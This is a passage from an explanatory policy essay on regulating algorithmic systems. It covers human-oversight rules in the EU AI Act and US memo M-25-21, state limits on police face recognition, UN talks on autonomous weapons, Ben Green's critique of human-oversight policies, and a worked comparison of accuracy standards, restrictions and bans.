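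The Act is more specific about human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. For software that identifies people at a distance, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In one experiment, untrained reviewers missed 21% of false matches with the hardest faces. If two reviewers each missed that share and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 4%. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to 21%. The Act also lets EU or national law exempt police and border agencies from this check where it would be disproportionate.

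When police search recorded images, the Act will forbid them from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the result, according to the copy of Article 26 on myctrl.tools. The European Commission's *Recital 35* describes the same limit for live face recognition. These rules are closer to Detroit's 2019 policy than to its settlement, because a decision based on a match and a lineup is not based solely on the match. Only the limits on live face recognition apply before December 2027.

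In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memo on federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. Agencies had until April 2026 to either put minimum protections in place for high-impact systems, including tests before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the memo doesn't cover national security systems. It doesn't bind city police or state benefits offices either, so it would not have protected Lipps in Fargo or Brian Russell in Michigan.

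State law fills some of that gap. At least 15 states restrict or regulate police face recognition, according to BridgeDetroit, and New Jersey requires the authorities to notify defendants. In 2021, Maine became the first state with strict statewide limits when it allowed searches only for serious crimes and required probable cause, according to POGO. If higher courts adopted the Kentucky judge's reasoning in Osorio's case, police nationwide would need corroboration.

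Rules on autonomous weapons are at a much earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. The 128 states in the underlying convention decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

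The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Even a binding treaty might not have covered the Minab strike or Lavender, because the UN's definition covers only weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. People formally approved the targets in both cases, so a treaty would also need to define real approval.

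### Can people do the checking?

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. Some banned decisions made entirely by machine, some required that officials could override the machine, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green argued that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They struggle to tell good advice from bad, and their overrides can introduce new errors and biases.

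He thought that the policies could therefore do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that would struggle to justify letting a faulty tool decide alone can say that a caseworker makes the final decision. This reassures the public, the agency buys the tool, and the caseworker takes the blame when something goes wrong. HMRC's defence that staff had made every decision to suspend payments fits part of this description.

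Imperfect human checks may still be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when officials had some involvement, though the cases may have differed. But if Green is right, agencies sometimes have a system only because human checks were promised. In those cases, using the system with checks should be compared with not using it at all.

Later evidence is a bigger problem for the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's child protection trial made better decisions than they would have by simply following the risk score. But they were free to disagree with it, while HMRC's temporary staff had instructions to stop payments first. Oversight seems to work in some conditions and fail in others, and an agency could use reliance drills to find out whether its own works.

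That supports Green's remedy more than his diagnosis. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. This would have stopped HMRC from assuming that new staff could replace experienced ones. An agency might still choose an easy test, and voters may approve a tool that mostly hurts people on benefits. But an agency that had to measure c before it started could no longer cite the presence of a caseworker alone as protection.

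Detroit's settlement avoids part of the problem by requiring evidence instead of relying on detectives to be vigilant. A supervisor can check the file for evidence such as a phone record, but can't easily tell whether a detective thought hard about a match.

### Accuracy standards, restrictions and bans

A government can respond to these problems by requiring better accuracy, restricting a system's use or banning it. The system in the earlier example screens a million people, 1,000 of whom the state is looking for. It finds 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose an accuracy standard cuts that 1% to 0.1%. A restriction would instead keep the same software but let the state screen only 100,000 people against whom it already has some evidence, including, we assume, 500 of the 1,000.

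| Policy | People wrongly flagged | People correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9,990 | 900 |
| Accuracy standard | 999 | 900 |
| Restriction | 995 | 450 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

If the 1,000 people have committed fraud, the accuracy standard looks best, because it spares about as many innocent people as the restriction and catches twice as many of the guilty. If they attended a peaceful protest, the people in the last column are victims too, and the accuracy standard does not protect them. So someone who thinks error is the main danger has good reason to support better accuracy, along with checks on each flag, while someone who is more afraid of effective control should want a restriction or a ban.

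American police have already used face recognition in ways that an accuracy standard would not prevent. POGO describes how officers in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, used it in 2020 to look for any "possible protest organizer" at an event calling for less police funding. More accurate software would have helped them. Detroit's policy forbids use at protests and allows searches only for serious violent crimes and home invasions, so it would prevent such a search if officers obeyed it.

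Hartzog thinks only a ban can stop the slide from useful searches to mass surveillance. Detroit's figures are some evidence against him, because use fell steeply there without a ban. But a court can enforce the city's promises only until 2028, and a later police chief may want more searches. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit that he welcomed the decline but the number should be zero.

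Bans can also have loopholes. Detroit says it has spent nothing on its own face recognition software since 2022, but the Michigan State Police can run searches for it under an agreement. A ban only on buying software would still allow those searches. Bans make more sense for some systems than for others. A city can do without face recognition in its streets, but a benefits agency has to check eligibility somehow, and a ban on data matching might just mean more forms for everyone.

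An accuracy standard could even increase surveillance by making a system easier to defend. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says the top-ranked algorithms in government tests now show very small differences between demographic groups. It adds that more cases like that of Dillon, who is white, could weaken the argument that the technology is biased. A city councillor who had opposed face recognition only because of bias might then vote for it. There is little direct evidence that official standards have had this effect, although HMRC treated its pilot's results as support for a much larger scheme.

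Governments could reduce this risk by capping the number of false flags as well as the rate. If an agency could make only 1,000 false flags a year, it could screen about 100,000 people with a false positive rate of 1%, or a million with a rate of 0.1%. But at 0.001%, it could screen 100 million, more than the population of Britain. The cap would still protect people from false accusations, but it would stop limiting surveillance just as the software became good enough to find every protester. A limit on what the software can be used for, such as Detroit's rule restricting it to violent crimes and home invasions, doesn't loosen as the software improves.
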